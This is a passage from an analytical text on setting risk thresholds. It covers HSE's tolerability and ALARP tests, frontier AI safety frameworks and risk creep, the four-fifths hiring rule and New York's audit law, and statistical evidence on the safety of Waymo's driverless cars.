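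HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once, because society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one each. It considers an accident that kills 50 or more people an intolerable risk if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The figure comes from industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites. But the criterion pairs a size of harm with a frequency, while California's SB 53 gives no frequency for its figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries.

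*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites aviation regulators' limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. At that limit, a pilot who flew 800 hours a year would face a yearly chance of about 1 in 1.25 million from one type of failure, slightly below HSE's lower boundary. But an aircraft has many parts that could fail catastrophically, so the pilot's total risk would be higher. It is hard to judge how strict a limit is without knowing what it covers and over what period.

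### When a precaution costs too much

In the middle zone, a firm must reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that the owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could refuse a precaution only if these were in "gross disproportion" to the risk. A precaution can therefore be compulsory even if it costs more than the harm it prevents.

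The comparison is a simple ratio:

disproportion = cost of the precaution / value of the harm it prevents

HSE tells its inspectors that the ratio of a safety measure's cost to its benefit may be higher where the risk is greater, but gives no formula for when the cost becomes grossly disproportionate. HSE's now-withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covered sites holding dangerous chemicals, mentioned a suggested maximum ratio of 10. In 2001, HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million. At a ratio of 10, a firm might have to spend up to £10 million for each death it could expect to prevent.

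In the earlier hiring vendor example, the expensive design change cost €20,000 per round and prevented €1,500 of harm. The ratio of cost to harm prevented is about 13, so the vendor could refuse the change even at the suggested maximum. If the cost fell to €10,000, the ratio would be just under 7, and a vendor close to its ceiling might have to pay for the change.

HSE does not consider whether an employer can afford a precaution, so a start-up with a dangerous product gets no more leeway than a large company. If several options pass the test, the firm must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper.

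Employers rarely do these calculations for everyday hazards because they can usually follow established good practice instead. However, HSE warns that a practice may be universal in an industry without being good. This matters for AI because companies often justify their safeguards by comparing them with their competitors'.

### A support assistant with a ceiling and a floor

Suppose a company runs an AI assistant that answers customers' questions in 1,000,000 conversations a month. In 1 of every 50,000 it gives harmful advice, such as telling someone to mix two cleaning products that produce a poisonous gas. That makes 20 harms a month. A filter that stops 90% of them leaves 2. The company has set its ceiling at 5 harms a month and its floor at 0.5. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

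The company may run the assistant only with the filter. Even then, 2 harms a month is in the middle zone, so the company has to look for further precautions. Suppose it values preventing one harm at £2,000 and treats a precaution's cost as grossly disproportionate once it exceeds five times the benefit.

A second filter would cost £4,000 a month and stop half of the remaining harms. That is one harm, valued at £2,000, so the ratio of cost to benefit is 2 and the company must buy the filter. The company could also have staff check every answer before the customer sees it. This would cost 50p per conversation, or £500,000 a month, and prevent at most one more harm. The ratio is 250, so the company does not have to do it.

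The company shouldn't rule out staff checks altogether, though. HSE expects employers who reject a precaution for a whole system to ask whether it would be reasonable in the most dangerous places. Suppose that 1% of conversations concern chemicals or medicines, and that these produce three quarters of the harms that get past both filters. Checking only those conversations would cost £5,000 a month and prevent 0.75 harms a month, a benefit worth £1,500. The cost is about 3.3 times the benefit, so the company must do it. The residual risk then falls to 0.25 harms a month, which is below the floor.

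The table shows what happens to the average number of harms per month if traffic grows and everything else stays the same.

| Conversations a month | No safeguards | First filter | Both filters | Both filters and targeted checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2,000,000 | 40 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 80 | 8 | 4 | 1 |

If traffic doubles while the company has only the first filter, 4 harms a month get through. That is still under the ceiling, which the assistant would reach at 2,500,000 conversations. The company must also specify whether the ceiling applies to the average or to each month. If harms occur at random and average 4 a month, about one month in five will have 6 or more.

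Growth also makes some precautions more reasonable. With twice the traffic, the second filter prevents 2 harms a month, worth £4,000. If its price stays the same, the ratio of its cost to the harm it prevents falls from 2 to 1. The cost of staff checks rises with traffic, so their ratio doesn't change.

Doubling the traffic does not change the risk to each customer. With the first filter, the chance of harm is still 1 in 500,000 conversations, or 2 per million. If the company had set its ceiling at 5 harms per million conversations, the assistant could grow indefinitely without reaching it. A ceiling on the rate protects each customer but does not limit the total harm the company does, as a ceiling on the total would. HSE considers both kinds of risk, since a low risk to each person can still add up to a total that society will not accept. The objection to a fixed total is that it penalises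 a useful product for being popular, even if customers would otherwise turn to something more dangerous.

The company would also need separate ceilings for harms of different severity, so that five customers with ruined carpets don't count the same as five in hospital.

### Four kinds of threshold

The assistant's harms happen often enough to be counted. For rarer and larger harms, companies often limit something other than the harm itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes four kinds of threshold. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

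| Threshold | What people measure or judge | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used to train the model | The EU's 10²⁵ operations | Misses small dangerous models and catches large harmless ones |
| Capability | What the model can do, before safeguards | Giving clear instructions for making a lethal, transmissible pathogen | Leaves out who will use the model and in what setting |
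| Outcome | Whether the model could uniquely enable a scenario that leads to a named disaster | Meta's threat scenarios | Depends on having thought of the right scenarios |
| Risk | How likely a harm is and how large it would be | A limit on catastrophic failures per flight hour | Requires estimates that are hard to make for frontier AI |

Only a risk threshold combines likelihood and severity, so it alone can directly set the upper limit of an acceptable band. The other three thresholds are proxies, and a company that uses one needs an argument that staying below it keeps the risk acceptable.

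Proxies can work well when there is a good argument linking them to harm. British limits on workers' exposure to hazardous substances are concentrations in the air, which an inspector can measure long before anyone falls ill. Regulators could set these limits because scientists had evidence about how exposure affects health. Where that evidence was poor or came from animals, the regulators added safety factors. For AI, there is very little equivalent evidence about how much harm follows from a given score on a test of hacking or biology.

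The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) treats capability thresholds as an effective compromise, since they are closer to the harm than compute thresholds and easier to measure than risk. A model that crosses one needs more safeguards, but releasing it may still be acceptable. The company applies a second threshold to decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

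The second threshold corresponds to the ceiling, and companies have tended to word it loosely. According to the Forum, OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. A company can be vague about when it has added enough safeguards even if it defines fairly exactly when it will start adding them.

### From a risk limit to a capability test

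Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds first and use them to help set capability thresholds. In one of their examples, a system must not raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Once a company chooses both numbers, it can estimate how capable a model would have to be to exceed the limit.

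Suppose a company decides that a model may add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a successful attack of some kind. Its analysts estimate that 200 groups a year attempt such an attack, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without the model. (These numbers are invented too.) Because the chances are small, the analysts can simply add them up:

200 × 1/100,000 = 0.2% a year

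A model that made each attempt 1.5 times as likely to succeed would raise this to 0.3%, which is the limit. To leave a margin for error, the company might set its capability threshold at a test result that indicates a 1.25-fold improvement. Its staff could then base most decisions on the test instead of estimating the risk again for every model.

This method lets anyone who disagrees with the threshold see which assumption to dispute, and it lets the company revise the threshold when the facts change. The company can also check whether it is unintentionally tolerating a much higher risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. By contrast, capability thresholds that companies choose directly may reflect what is easy to test or what the next model is likely to pass.

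An obvious objection is that nobody knows the inputs. If 2,000 groups a year attempted the attack instead of 200, the chance without the model would be 2%, and a 1.5-fold improvement would add one percentage point, ten times the limit. To stay within 0.1 points, the company would need to keep the improvement below 1.05-fold. An improvement that small would be very hard to detect in an experiment with human participants.

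Aviation regulators can estimate failure rates from long records and well-understood faults. The Frontier Model Forum points out that frontier AI has no comparable history, may fail in unprecedented ways and interacts with society in ways that are hard to model. OECD.AI's post *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which reports on discussions around the AI Action Summit, similarly tells readers to "beware the analogy" with nuclear power and aviation. A company with a finished model also has a commercial reason to believe a figure of 200 groups rather than 2,000.

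Koessler and colleagues accept that risk estimates are unreliable, and for now they want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds when making decisions. They would give risk thresholds a more direct role if the estimates improved.

The objection seems decisive against releasing a model merely because its estimated risk is below some number. It is weaker against using risk estimates to choose a capability threshold, because a company that sets the threshold at a 1.5-fold improvement without doing the arithmetic is still making an unwritten assumption about how many attackers there are.

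For uncertain hazards, HSE advises testing how much an answer depends on the assumptions that fill gaps in knowledge, taking stricter precautions as uncertainty grows, and sometimes giving more weight to how bad an accident would be than to how likely it is. A company following this advice would plan for 2,000 groups unless it had good evidence for fewer. It might sometimes hold back a harmless model as a result, and how often that is acceptable is partly a question of values.

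### Total risk and added risk

The limit of 0.1 percentage points in the last example applies to marginal risk, which is the risk that one model adds. An absolute limit would cap the total chance of an attack from any source. The difference becomes important once several companies release similar models.

Suppose that the chance of an attack starts at 0.2% a year and that each release may add up to 0.1 percentage points to the risk from existing tools, including rivals' models. If every release adds the full amount, the chance rises to 0.3% after the first, 0.4% after the second and 1.2% after the tenth. That is six times the original figure, although every company has kept to its limit. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". If the limit were measured from the original 0.2% instead, the second release would break it.

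One careless company can have the same effect much faster. If it releases a model that raises the chance to 1.2% at once, a rival's equally capable model may then add nothing to that chance, so the rival can release a model it would have had to withhold the day before.

Companies have a reasonable argument for judging a model by its marginal risk. Withholding a model that gives attackers nothing new protects nobody and may send customers to a less careful developer. The Forum adds that a fixed standard could hold back companies whose rivals ignore it, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI.

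This argument is strongest when the rival's model is free to download, since nobody can recall the copies. It is much weaker when the rival runs the model on its own computers, because the rival might still improve its safeguards or a government might order it to withdraw the model. Either step would achieve less once attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Models with similar test scores may also differ in price, ease of use or how well their safeguards resist attack.

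In June 2025, the Forum described how its members handled the problem. Microsoft and Amazon compared a model with tools already available. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessment of a model's risk before safeguards. But it could reconsider the safeguards it required if a competitor passed the same capability threshold without equivalent protection. Google wrote that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other companies adopted them. Some members have since revised their frameworks.

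OpenAI attached the most conditions. It could relax its requirements if another company had released a similar system without comparable safeguards, but only after rigorously confirming that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The announcement is valuable because it lets outsiders see that a standard has been lowered. The last condition is weaker, since a company can meet it with poor safeguards if the competitor's are worse.

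A fixed ceiling on total risk, combined with a limit on what each model may add, would prevent risk creep. But no single company can enforce the ceiling, because the total also depends on what other companies release.

### The numbers companies have published

Few companies have published anything that would let outsiders calculate their risk tolerance, meaning the maximum risk they will accept. In a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on how well they defined it. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and the other nine scored below 10%.

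OpenAI and xAI gave figures for severity. xAI's figures were more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would be well above xAI's figure but might not meet OpenAI's definition. Neither company said how likely such an event would have to be for it to refuse to release a model. Stelling and colleagues found no company that combined severity with probability.

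Some companies have put numbers on capabilities or safeguards instead. OpenAI set a capability threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model would cross it if it helped produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and kept up that pace for several months. This threshold is measurable, although people could disagree about what counts as a generation.

In its August 2025 framework, xAI required that its models answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, which are requests for dangerous help that a model should refuse. Stelling and colleagues apparently did not count this as a measurable limit on safeguards, since they reported finding none.

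A success rate of 1 in 20 is clear enough to test, but it is only weakly connected to harm. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 20 chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). In practice, attempts are not independent, and a company may ban a user who keeps trying. The risk also depends on how many people ask and what they could do with an answer. A rate of 1 in 20 might be tolerable for requests to pick a simple lock, but far too high for instructions that would let an amateur start an epidemic.

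Google DeepMind set no criteria for accepting one important risk, misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It described its thresholds for this risk as exploratory. That was candid, but it gave nobody a way to predict when the company would hold back such a model.

Stelling and colleagues give two reasons for making risk tolerance explicit. Otherwise, a company sets its tolerance implicitly through its choice of safeguards, which makes the tolerance hard for others to question. A published number also makes it obvious when the company weakens its standards. Stelling and colleagues found almost no sign that companies had sought outside guidance or public input on how much risk to accept. Google DeepMind scored highest on this, at 10%, because it drew on research and on information from industry forums.

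### Who should decide

A company that builds an AI system usually knows the most about it, and can reasonably set its own acceptable band for contained uses. The company with the support assistant can count harms, compensate customers and tighten the filter, and consumer law applies if it does these things badly. But it earns money from every conversation while its customers suffer the harm, so it has a reason to set the ceiling too high. The EU's AI Act accepts this conflict to some extent by letting providers make the first judgement about what is acceptable.

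Business customers can correct some of the bias. A pharmacy chain that licenses the assistant could write a lower ceiling into its contract, because it knows its customers ask about medicines. This works if the buyer has bargaining power and cares about the people at risk. But the buyer may care mainly about price, and the people who get the bad advice usually have no say in the contract.

Neither arrangement suits catastrophic risks from frontier models. The victims of an engineered epidemic may never have used the model. HSE's stricter limit for the public reflects the view that people deserve more protection from risks they have not chosen, and it would be odd to let the company imposing the risk decide how much protection they get. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers,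 agrees that the final decision on trading risks against benefits needs public debate and appropriate governance.

In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took a firmer position in *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), writing that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". Britain's AI Security Institute tests models, but it is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. The Committee notes that this arrangement does not guarantee any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

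There are precedents for what the Committee wants. Parliament discussed the reports on Canvey Island before ministers made their decision. For hazardous substances at work, one committee reviewed the science to see whether it could identify an exposure level with minimal risk to health. If it couldn't, a second committee, which included employers and employees, recommended a limit that took account of costs. The public could comment before the limit took effect. A similar process for AI would let specialists estimate what a model could do without leaving them to decide how many deaths are tolerable.

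Public involvement can lead to limits that the statistics alone would not support. In 1993, four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay. The historic death rate for such activities was low, but the public supported compulsory licensing for companies that provide them, and licensing began in 1996. HSE presents this as a legitimate result, because society expects a very high standard of care from those who take charge of young people. Critics could reasonably reply that the money spent on licensing might have saved more lives elsewhere. Layfield thought public opinion should "underlie the evaluation of risk", and the UK government's *Managing risks to the public* advises officials to involve the public alongside their technical analysis. Under either approach, a government might set a much lower limit for chatbot harms to children than for equally serious harms to adults.

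Governments may also set the limit badly, because they know less than developers about the newest models and may want the investment and tax revenue that AI companies bring. A national limit also has little effect abroad, and the Committee acknowledges that companies in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Britain could perhaps keep an unsafe model off its own market, but that would not stop someone abroad from using the model to attack British hospitals. The Committee is therefore also collecting evidence on a global convention on AI safety and security, which Britain could pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027.

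## Testing against the band when harms can be counted: hiring tools and driverless cars

Hiring and driving should be among the easier uses of AI to test against a limit on harm, because employers can count the applicants they reject and police can count crashes. But small counts are unreliable, and a firm may have good reasons not to publish what it counts.

### The four-fifths rule

US regulators have had a numerical test for unequal hiring since 1978. Under the *four-fifths rule*, an employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate among the groups. Federal agencies generally treat a result below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that the process disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. The rule comes from EEOC (1978), the employee selection guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination.

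Suppose an employer selects 60 of 200 men and 42 of 200 women. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, and the ratio is

0.21 / 0.30 = 0.7

This is below 0.8, and the employer would have had to select 48 women to reach that threshold. The hiring tool that interviewed 14% of men and 6% of women fails badly, at 0.43. But the tool in the AI Act example, which the vendor stopped improving at 11% and 9%, would pass with 0.82.

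The 0.8 line works more like the start of the middle zone in the British scheme than like the ceiling of an acceptable band. An employer below the line may keep its hiring process if it can validate it, for instance by showing that applicants' scores predict how well they do the job. It should also look for an equally valid process with less adverse impact. An employer above the line can still be found to have caused adverse impact if the gap is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. The guidelines therefore set no ratio that by itself forces an employer to drop its process or guarantees that the process is acceptable.

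The rule may not last much longer at the federal level. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice within the US government, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. According to the Justice Department, the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race, because unequal results could make an employer liable whatever its intent. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that the opinion binds only the EEOC and does not change the law. But the EEOC has asked the White House to review its proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Ogletree Deakins reports that the federal agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027.

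Some states are moving the other way. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes an Illinois law that, since January 2026, has made it a civil rights violation to use AI in employment decisions if the effect is discriminatory. The law also specifically bans using zip codes as a stand-in for protected groups.

The Justice Department's complaint points to a real weakness of numerical limits, which is that the easiest way to meet a ratio may be to choose people by sex or race. The 1978 guidelines reduce that pressure by letting employers defend an unequal result with evidence that the process predicts performance. A fixed limit with no such defence, like the employer's three-quarters rule in the earlier example, would be more likely to become a quota, so it is safer to use the ratio as a reason to investigate.

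### When the numbers are too small, or very large

Suppose an employer has only 20 male and 20 female applicants, and selects six men and four women. The ratio is 0.67, which fails. Selecting just one more woman would raise the ratio to 0.83, which passes.

Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, found in simulations that the rule often raised a false alarm when the groups did not differ. A simple probability calculation shows roughly how often this can happen. If every applicant has an independent 30% chance of selection, then in rounds with 20 men and 20 women, one group's rate will fall below four fifths of the other's about 62% of the time, and women will be the group behind in half of those rounds. This happens in about 15% of rounds with 200 of each, and almost never with 2,000 of each.

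Small hiring rounds can also hide a real bias. If a tool's true selection rates are 30% for men and 21% for women, the women's observed rate will still reach four fifths of the men's in about 42% of rounds with 20 men and 20 women. An employer that hires a few people at a time therefore learns almost nothing from one round.

When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the remedy is to collect more data. Under the EEOC guidelines, regulators may consider results over a longer period, or results from the same procedure used in the same way elsewhere. A vendor could combine figures from all the employers that use its tool, but combined figures can hide one employer whose results are very poor, perhaps because it set the tool up differently.

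Conversely, when the numbers are very large, an employer can pass the test despite a gap that chance would rarely produce. Suppose it selects 600 of 2,000 men and 500 of 2,000 women. The women's selection rate is 0.83 of the men's, which passes, but chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand rounds. At the men's rate, another 100 women would have been selected. A regulator that looked only at the ratio would miss this shortfall, which is presumably why the guidelines allow smaller gaps to count as adverse impact when they are statistically and practically significant.

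### Passing ratios that hide unfairness

Even a perfect ratio from plenty of data doesn't prove that a tool is fair. The table shows invented results for 400 applicants.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 20 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 50 of 200 |
| Black applicants | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 50 of 200 |
| Total | 50 of 200 | 50 of 200 | 100 of 400 |

Men and women have the same selection rate, and so do Black and white applicants, so both ratios are exactly 1. But Black women and white men are selected at only two thirds of the rate of Black men and white women. This disparity shows up only in the rates for each combination of race and sex, which are less reliable because these groups are smaller.

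Selection rates also don't measure whether the tool picked the right people. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, of whom 30 men and 50 women are well qualified, and the tool picks the 30 qualified men and 30 of the qualified women. The ratio is again 1, yet the tool rejects 20 qualified women but no qualified men. To detect this, the employer needs a trustworthy measure of who was qualified. Its records of past hiring decisions can't provide one if those decisions were biased.

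Finally, one stage of a hiring process may offset another. If the whole process shows no adverse impact, federal agencies usually don't ask the employer to examine each part under the guidelines. Interviewers who favour women could therefore make up for a screening tool that rejects too many of them in the final numbers, but the women the tool rejected would never have met an interviewer.

### New York's audits without a passing mark

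New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, instead requires an annual independent audit of any automated tool that an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The auditor calculates selection rates or scores by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, then calculates the ratios between groups. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. An employer that fails to do so can face a penalty of up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

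Local Law 144 requires employers to measure the outcome but sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.43 and keep using the tool without violating the law, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The hope was that job seekers would avoid biased tools and that employers would choose better ones to avoid embarrassment.

*Null Compliance* (2024) tested whether employers were taking the first step, publication. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The researchers checked what the students found and also wrote to the employers.

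The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit. The students often ran out of time after clicking through 17 to 19 pages on average. None of the reports contained enough explanation to help an applicant decide whether to apply.

These figures don't show that the other 95% broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might use one in a way the law doesn't cover. The city's rules apply if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could buy identical software and have different obligations because one gives the score slightly less weight, and each employer judges for itself whether the rules apply. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did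 not apply to them. The study calls this "null compliance", because nobody outside the company can tell whether the absence is lawful.

Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, if not most, failed the four-fifths rule, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories. Employers may withhold audits because a bad ratio gives an applicant's lawyer evidence for a discrimination case, which could cost far more than the city's penalty. If so, those with bad results have the strongest reason not to publish, and the published results are weak evidence about the tools in use. Audits also left out about a fifth of the ratios because the groups were too small, and most of the omitted ratios were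 for indigenous groups.

The city did little to find the missing audits. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls to the city's 311 helpline about automated hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law. Cunningham and Witt add that the department received very few complaints and did not check whether its system was capturing them.

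The 17 problems are possible breaches of the law's rules on audits and notices, and they don't show whether any applicant suffered discrimination. But they weaken a common argument for fixed requirements, that outsiders can easily check whether they are met. Checking that a published audit is complete is one of the simplest enforcement tasks, and the city still missed most of what the state found. According to DLA Piper, the department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including that it handle complaints better and conduct interviews about how employers use their tools.

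More enforcement would not remove employers' reason to hide bad results. The city could instead collect the audits itself, including a count of applicants, and require employers to report which tools they use even when they think the law doesn't cover them. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, doesn't require bias audits, but courts may consider an employer's testing for bias when they judge a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to test, although those that fear the results may still choose not to.

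### From mirrors and brakes to a careful driver

Traditional vehicle rules are mostly about equipment. US federal standards, for example, have long required rear-view mirrors. These rules don't cover how well someone drives, because governments license drivers separately. A car driven by software has no use for mirrors, and it can have perfect brakes and still fail to detect a cyclist.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead sets a standard for results. The government must write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads safer than they would be without such vehicles. In 2025, the government said it planned to put the full system into effect in the second half of 2027.

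A careful and competent driver is a stricter standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at a phone. It is also much harder to measure. British courts use nearly the same phrase to decide whether a motorist drove carelessly, but they judge one incident at a time. Comparing crash rates would require knowing how many miles careful drivers cover and how often they crash, and nobody keeps that record.

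United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems and came into force in 2021, avoids this problem by describing a model driver. In its guidance, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that another car is cutting in dangerously and a further 0.75 seconds to begin braking, then slows at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 19 metres before braking starts. The automated system should avoid any collision that the model driver could have avoided. The regulation also includes fixed requirements, such as a device that records when the system was driving.

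A model driver lets people test a car against the standard before release, but only in situations that someone has modelled. It would not have helped with the test car in Arizona, whose software never reached a stable classification of what it had detected. To find out how a car performs in other situations, people have to count outcomes on the road.

### How many clean miles are enough

Serious failures are rare, so a test may end without any. How much a clean record proves depends on its length. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. The chance that it never fails is

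(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Testers usually want to know the highest failure rate that would still leave at least a 5% chance of such a clean record. To find it, they set the expression equal to 0.05 and take natural logarithms:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000, which is the 95% upper bound.

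Without its filters, the customer support assistant from the earlier example gave harmful advice in 1 of every 50,000 conversations. To show that a new version does better, the company would need 3 × 50,000, or 150,000, conversations without harm. In normal use the assistant has that many in less than five days, but before release someone would have to produce and check them all. Asking the same 1,000 questions 150 times would not be enough, because the trials would not be independent.

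For cars, the numbers are far larger. In 2013, 1.09 people died in the United States for every 100 million miles that vehicles travelled. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used this figure in 2016 to calculate how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they were safer:

3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

All 275 million miles would have to pass without a death. If someone dies, the test can continue but takes longer. The table treats deaths as independent random events and uses the 95% upper bounds that follow from that assumption.

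| Deaths so far | Upper bound on the expected number | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million |

A good car can easily fail at the first attempt. If its true death rate were a fifth of the human rate, it would cause an average of 0.6 deaths in 275 million miles, with about a 45% chance of at least one. Failure would mean that there was not yet enough evidence to call the car safer than human drivers, not that it was dangerous.

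### Waymo's crash record

The best current evidence comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside a benchmark for human drivers on the same kinds of road. The approximate counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences.

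| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |

The counts include crashes that other drivers caused and injuries to people outside the Waymo car. Waymo had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, against 93 expected from human drivers. Its smallest improvement over human drivers was in rear-end collisions. It had 88 of these with injuries, against 169 expected, and they made up nearly half of all its injury crashes.

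In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied the method to the cars' first 56.7 million miles. The benchmark starts from police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because human drivers crash more often in dense parts of a city.

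Waymo must report far more of its crashes than human drivers do, which could skew the comparison. US road safety officials estimate that police never hear about 32% of human injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. The estimate is national and may not fit these cities. Without the correction, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be about 74% lower. The serious-injury and airbag benchmarks have no such correction, which if anything probably makes human drivers look safer.

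The serious-injury figure has a different weakness, since it is based on about three Waymo crashes. Waymo counts a crash in this category only if the police report confirms a death or serious injury, and marks the case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Three more confirmed cases would double Waymo's count, but the reduction compared with human drivers would still be about 90%. It is therefore fairly secure that there is a reduction, though its exact size is uncertain.

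A more important objection is that Waymo compares itself with all human drivers in the area, including drunk ones and those in old cars. The age of the cars seems to matter little. In a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Nobody has similarly compared Waymo's crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers, because traffic records don't show how many miles they drive.

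So the data are much better evidence on the British Act's second question, whether roads would be safer, than on its first, about careful and competent drivers. To match Waymo on injuries, careful drivers would have to crash less than a fifth as often as the average driver. That seems a demanding standard, but the published figures don't rule out that careful drivers meet it. The figures also come from cities with little snow, and the benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, although people crash more often at night.

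Safer driving per mile doesn't guarantee fewer crashes in total, because the total also depends on which trips the taxis replace. Waymo calculates, incorrectly, that its service could cause a net increase only if it raised total driving by more than 80%, which it thinks unrealistic. If every Waymo trip replaced a human-driven one, the miles could grow more than fivefold before injury crashes returned to their old level. But if people took a Waymo instead of a train, the extra driving would add some risk from the first mile.

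### What injuries reveal about deaths

Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes as a separate category, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison. The 3/*n* rule supports this. Even if nobody had died in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, just above the 1.09 in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. If all three serious crashes had killed someone, the bound would be about 2.9. So although the data show a large reduction in injuries, the death rate could be well below the human average or, less probably, above it.

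The figure of 1.09 isn't quite the right benchmark for Waymo either. It covers deaths on all American roads, including freeways and country roads, while Waymo counts its own vehicles that are in crashes on city streets. Counting crashes can also give a lower rate than counting the vehicles in them. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles is as safe as those drivers, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with the rate of one crash per 200 miles.

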